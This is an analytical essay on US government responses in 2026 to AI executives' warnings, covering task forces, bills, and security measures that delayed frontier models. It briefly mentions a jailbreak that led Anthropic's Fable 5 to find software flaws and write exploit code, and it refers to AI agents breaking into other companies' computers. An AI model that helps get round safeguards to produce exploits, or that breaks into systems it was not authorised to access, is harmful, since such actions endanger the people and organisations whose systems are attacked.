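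Official websites soon changed their wording to match. The front page of the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says that "America is in a race for Super Intelligence" and that "We intend to win it." The main presidential orders it displays date from July and November 2025, so the page does not mark the moment when Washington joined the race that Aschenbrenner had described. The White House's *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan* likewise repeats the 2025 Action Plan's claim that the country is in a race for global dominance, with the new term in place of the old one. Word counts of government documents, like the one by Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, will show a large rise in mentions of superintelligence after September 2026, but most of that rise will reflect the change of term rather than a change in policy.

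### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Clayton in charge of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Trump wrote that its purpose is to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". The vice-president and the defence and Treasury secretaries are members, and three vice-chairs come from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and will consult consumers, religious organisations, companies and others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

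The task force's known powers are small. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that it has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for, which puts the deadline around the start of February 2027. The report will also cover how the government handles the disclosure of security breaches. *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) adds that recommendations are to follow on how agencies can respond better under their existing powers.

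Under its charter, the group is to plan for AI-enabled threats to society while preventing "overregulation and regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means that an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. Karpf was similarly suspicious of the AI companies, but he wanted the government to respond by regulating them more firmly, while the charter treats that suspicion as a reason to regulate them less. When the people giving a warning have money at stake, suspicion of their motives can lead to less regulation whether or not the warning is true.

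The choice of Clayton as chairman fits the older worry that alarm about AI will put it under the control of the security services. He oversees the intelligence agencies, has called AI a national security issue and told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". But two of the three vice-chairs run civilian bodies, and the task force has not taken over any agency's work. Its stated aim would make it part of the race, but its first assignment is to study risk. It has not yet restrained or sped up anything, so it is not yet a race measure or a safety measure.

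### Guardrails, if China allows

Trump's language softened in November. Early in the month he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

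This was a real shift from "hoax", although only in words. It also brought Trump's stated position closer to Amodei's than either would probably admit. Both accepted some restraint on the condition that America kept its lead. They disagreed about how dangerous AI was and how much restraint was possible without losing that lead, and evidence might change people's minds on both questions. But such a condition is easy to abuse, because an official who dislikes a rule can always say that the lead is too small to allow it.

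Amodei, for his part, praised the channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi had agreed on in September.

### Three proposals in Congress

By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None is law. Though they differ in how far they go, all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

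| Proposal | Sponsor | What stands out |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for harm their models do to outsiders unintentionally, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

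Congress has not yet passed these safety measures, but they are the kind the September warnings asked for. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's plan, since it would put evaluators inside the laboratories and create a way to limit speed. It also meets Karpf's main objection, because the evaluators would work for the government. The resemblance to Amodei's plan suggests that the warnings influenced the draft, though the idea of resident inspectors could have come from banking, where Amodei found it. Most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start, but Amodei feared a much more dangerous swarm within six to twelve months.

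Their prospects improved with the November elections. Parekh (2026) points out in *AI* that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. But Trump can veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so many Republicans would have to vote against the president on a subject he cares about.

### Appeals from Paris and New York

Governments outside Washington and Beijing were more receptive. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signers committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The United States, China, Google and Meta did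 not sign.

Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI's risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. His appeal is a clear case of macrosecuritisation because it doesn't present any country as a rival. Guterres can call a meeting, but he cannot make a great power attend or accept inspectors. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union at least both submitted plans for controlling atomic energy to the United Nations.

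### Amodei's second essay

In November, Amodei (2026) turned from companies to Congress. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier more generally. Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators, and Parekh reports that it was already applying a 14-day version of the speed limit to itself.

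The speed limit directly addresses the commercial race. A company that holds back alone loses customers to those that do not, but a legal limit would also hold back its American competitors, so the company would lose nothing to them. Writing the limit into law also answers part of the complaint about self-regulation, although Anthropic would again have a head start in complying.

Amodei still presented China as a rival. He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and again asked the United States to maintain export controls while it sought cooperation with China. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He had heard officials cite China for two months as their reason for refusing a slowdown, but he still cited China in his own case for one. He may believe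 the argument, and he may also think that no American politician would listen without it.

### Looking for a race that the warnings caused

If the warnings backfired, there should be some new effort to build AI faster that officials justified by them. The table sorts what followed.

| What happened | Kind | Likely connection with the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord, 29 September | Weak safety measure | Close, though the agents' attacks also created pressure |
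| Order renaming AI, 29 September | Neither | None apparent |
| Super Intelligence Force, 4 October | Neither so far | Some, since it will report on risks three weeks after Trump called the gravest one a hoax |
| Trump's remarks on guardrails, November | Neither, being words | Possible |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Weak safety measure | Possible, since OpenAI and Anthropic signed |
| UN appeal, 23 November | Neither yet, but a request for safety measures | Possible |
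| Three proposals in Congress, by 4 December | Safety measures if they pass | Probable for the SAFE AI Act |

None of these is a race measure, and none brought new funding or deregulation that officials justified by the warnings. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reported that Trump backed more data centres on the day of the accord, but he had already ordered faster permits for them in July 2025. On 8 October the administration launched a set of science initiatives, described in the White House's *Trump Administration Announces the Most Ambitious Set of Science Initiatives This Century* (2026). Any money for AI in that package would count as a backfire only if officials had added it because of the warnings. The Genesis Mission had made AI for science a federal priority a year earlier.

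The law also had not changed by early December in any way that made racing easier. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* contrasts the hands-off policy of 2025 with a more careful later one. Some of the caution came before the executives spoke, since the government had already temporarily forced two of Anthropic's models off the market in June.

The changes in speech were mostly towards restraint, from "hoax" to "guardrails". Even these may have come less from the essays than from the incidents behind them. Basu describes the accord as Washington's answer to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Break-ins by AI agents into other companies' computers resemble fallout in children's milk more than a forecast of extinction, because the harm has already happened and someone has to explain it. If Pachocki, Coxon and Amodei had kept quiet, Trump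 would probably still have had to respond to the break-ins, perhaps later and without a ceremony.

September 2026 is therefore evidence against a strong backfire, but a poor test of a weaker one. The administration had been racing since it took office, and a government that already believes "nothing else matters" if China wins can hardly become more convinced. The same warnings might have had more effect on a government that had not made up its mind. Congress had also had less than three months to spend money, and a classified programme would leave no public trace for years.

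The warnings may also have done harm by turning Republicans against a slowdown. Basu calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman", and once Trump had described slowing down as a conspiracy that helps China, a Republican who favoured it had to contradict him. Polls that month still found that majorities in both parties thought AI was moving too fast. If Republican voters move towards the president's view over the next year, the executives will have made restraint harder to achieve without making anyone race. The task force's report in February and the votes on the three proposals will be better evidence than officials' statements in the autumn. They will be especially useful if a Republican who once supported testing rules cites the slowdown campaign as a reason to oppose them.

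## Security powers used in 2026 to hold AI companies back

The administration refused a slowdown in September, but it had spent part of the summer slowing American AI companies down. In June 2026 officials cited national security to seek early access to new models, force two off the market and delay the full release of a third. In the autumn the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects government secrets, reportedly asked companies to stop some of their research. In these cases the government used security powers to slow companies down, whereas people who fear that warnings will backfire tend to assume that governments speed up once AI becomes a security matter.

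Conner (2026) called the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article in the legal publication Lawfare. Conner had already made this argument in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. No law requires a company to get permission to release a model, and no single step created a licensing system, but Conner thought the steps together amounted to one.

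### The order of 2 June

In April, Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos had exceptional hacking abilities, and released it only to selected partners. Conner traces the new policy to that announcement. According to Lawfare, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had an "outsized" role in White House AI policy after Mythos. Bessent said in September that "we can't pause".

Officials argued for weeks about how to respond. A May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump shelved that draft and signed an order setting the period at 30 days, without the usual ceremony, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*.

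The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs agencies to build a classified set of tests for hacking ability, which the NSA's director uses to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Under a voluntary framework, the developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it, and officials help choose those partners. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorised a mandatory licence. Just Security noted that he could not lawfully have created one without a new law or existing power from Congress, and the order cited none.

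These measures were a response to the danger of cyberattack. Trump wrote of "global AI dominance" and of deploying the best technology rapidly, and did not mention extinction or loss of control. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight* asks whether the aim was to reduce risk or to use AI for military advantage. The order could serve both purposes, because an agency that examines a model for a month also learns how it could use the model.

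The administration finished the framework in early August and kept it secret. Two months later, Conner still could not find out which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Nineteen days without Fable

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar every foreign national from both, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

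Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter did not specify the security concern. The company later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, and that the government had learned of their report. The researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

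Anthropic thought this was a poor reason to withdraw a product with hundreds of millions of users. It found that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws and produce the same demonstration. If so, the ban did little to hinder anyone who wanted to do harm. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it described tests that others could repeat, while the government published no evidence.

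The Commerce Department let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused harmless requests more often. It had also promised officials earlier access to its strongest models, help from its staff, and computing power for government tests.

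Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* mentions the suspicion that officials were not seriously frightened and wanted to hurt a company they disliked. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Amodei had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. A grudge may explain how harshly officials acted, but not why they also held back OpenAI, which was on better terms with the administration.

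### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary request

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone. It showed officials what the model could do, and at their request it first released the model on 26 June to a small group of partners, whose names it gave to the government. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the people defending computer systems. OpenAI judged that the model fell short of the company's "critical" level of hacking ability.

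On 8 July the administration cleared a broad launch, according to an Axios report that Conner cites. OpenAI had agreed to wait, but two weeks earlier it had seen the government shut off a competitor's best models. Conner calls the export controls an implicit threat to every other developer. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also describes the June order as an involuntary approval system in practice, so the criticism doesn't come only from Trump's opponents. A White House official denied giving approvals at all, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report.

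*From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk intelligence company RANE, warned that the limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. Officials would have known this objection well, since they had used it themselves to argue against regulation, but they delayed the models anyway. A Commerce Department spokesman told Fortune (2026) that the department had worked to keep America "the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security".

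### The request to stop code-breaking research

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps bank transfers, passwords and state secrets private. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that by the autumn, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the government that their AI was progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics needed to break it. The companies had not broken the main systems, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei also reports that one fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work.

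The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Reuters' sources said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google's had nearly stopped in November (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*). VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied.

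In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly told the government (Anthropic, 2026). They saw no immediate threat to the public and said the newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They did not mention a request to pause.

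They did argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The heads of both companies had supported a slowdown in September, but now their companies were using a version of the argument officials had used against them. The two positions are compatible, since finding a weak code early gives people time to replace it, while building a more powerful model may only add to the danger. But a company could easily use the same argument to defend almost any research.

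The government's account of the threat was unclear. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, but the same day it and two other agencies reported in a joint notice that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work, limit what commercial users could do, and let it see important findings first.

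### Which warnings officials acted on

Companies or their researchers supplied the alarming information in each case. Anthropic described what Mythos could do, Amazon's researchers reported a jailbreak, OpenAI showed officials GPT-5.6, and the laboratories disclosed their progress on cryptography. Except for the Mythos announcement, the government heard these warnings before the public did. All of them concerned abilities that officials could test, and none depended on believing that AGI was near.

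Without them, the government would probably have acted later. It would have noticed new models' hacking abilities once people used the models, but it could hardly have discovered unpublished mathematics inside a private company. The cryptography request is therefore the clearest case here of a warning that caused restraint.

These officials were trying to protect the nation from foreign enemies, which in securitisation theory usually points towards a race. A warning that a rival may build a technology first is a reason to hurry, but a warning that a rival may steal or misuse what Americans have built is a reason to restrict access to it, and sometimes to stop producing it until it is better protected.

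### Slower releases and continued development

Keeping a model from the public for a few weeks does not stop its maker from training the next one. The government cleared GPT-5.6 on 8 July, and OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-6 Astra eight weeks later.

| Measure | Effect on release | Effect on development | What stayed secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| June order | Up to 30 days of government access first | None required | The tests, the threshold and the finished framework |
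| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fable off the market for 19 days | Slight at most, though the ban covered foreign staff | The government's evidence |
| Limits on GPT-5.6 | 12 days until officials cleared a broad launch | None known | How officials judged the model |
| Cryptography request | Companies withheld their methods | A reported pause in one field | The request itself, for weeks, and the methods |

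Only the cryptography request restrained research inside the companies, and it covered one subject. General models may keep getting better at mathematics even if nobody directs them at code-breaking. The NSA is one of the world's leading code-breakers, so seeing the companies' findings first could give it an advantage while the companies hold back. Nobody outside the government can tell whether it is using the pause to repair American systems, to attack foreign ones, or both.

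The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar bargain in 1963, when they stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere but continued underground. The Trump administration was also hurrying to use AI in government. A national security directive issued around the time of the June order set deadlines for buying and deploying AI across the armed forces and intelligence agencies, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

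VandeHei reports that the administration has secretly "rejected or pulled back several models". If so, it has held companies back more than the public record shows. He does not name the models or say how long the delays lasted. The same secrecy could hide a crash programme, so it is unclear from the public cases whether the government as a whole has been slowing down or speeding up.

### Weaker standards for military AI

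Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, argue that talk of a race has already made military AI less safe. Their 2025 paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, is about risk thresholds, the levels of harm that a society will accept from a technology. Analysts worked out such thresholds for nuclear systems during the Cold War, and engineers still use the approach to judge defence equipment and other systems whose failure can kill people. They must show that a system meets the threshold before anyone relies on it.

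Governments have not agreed on thresholds for AI. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have set their own instead, and have justified them by pointing to an arms race and to speculative existential risks. If losing the race would be a catastrophe, an unreliable model can look like an acceptable risk. Khlaaf and West also say these groups have replaced established safety methods with vaguer ones, a practice they call "safety revisionism", which makes it easier for armed forces to adopt AI quickly. Fear for national security could therefore damage it, by leaving the military dependent on systems its enemies can exploit.

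Some events in 2026 support them. After Fable was withdrawn, Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, because neither companies nor governments had an agreed standard for when to act. Companies were again proposing how to measure the risks of their own products. The NSA's threshold takes that decision away from the companies, but it is classified, so the public has no more say than before. The Pentagon, as a military customer, also pushed against Anthropic's limits in their dispute, although those limits concerned what the military could use the models for more than how reliable the models were.

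The June directive, by contrast, suggests that security officials don't always relax safety standards in a race. According to the Arms Control Association, it departed from earlier guidance by requiring "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" of AI across the national security agencies. But a duty to test doesn't set a threshold that a system must meet before it is used. An agency can test a targeting system thoroughly, find that it often makes mistakes, and deploy it anyway if nobody has decided how many mistakes are too many.

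The export controls and the limits on GPT-5.6 are much weaker evidence for or against this argument, because they concerned outsiders using commercial models for hacking. A government that strictly limits who else gets a powerful model can still be careless about how its own forces use one.

Khlaaf and West's case also seems stronger against talk of a race than against talk of extinction. Trump and Vance dismissed the warnings about existential risk, yet their administration still pushed the armed forces to adopt AI quickly because China was reason enough. Showing that existential warnings lowered the standards would require a procurement decision in which officials accepted a less reliable system because they believed superintelligence was close. It would also help to compare the failure rates the Pentagon accepts from AI with those it accepts from other equipment doing the same job.
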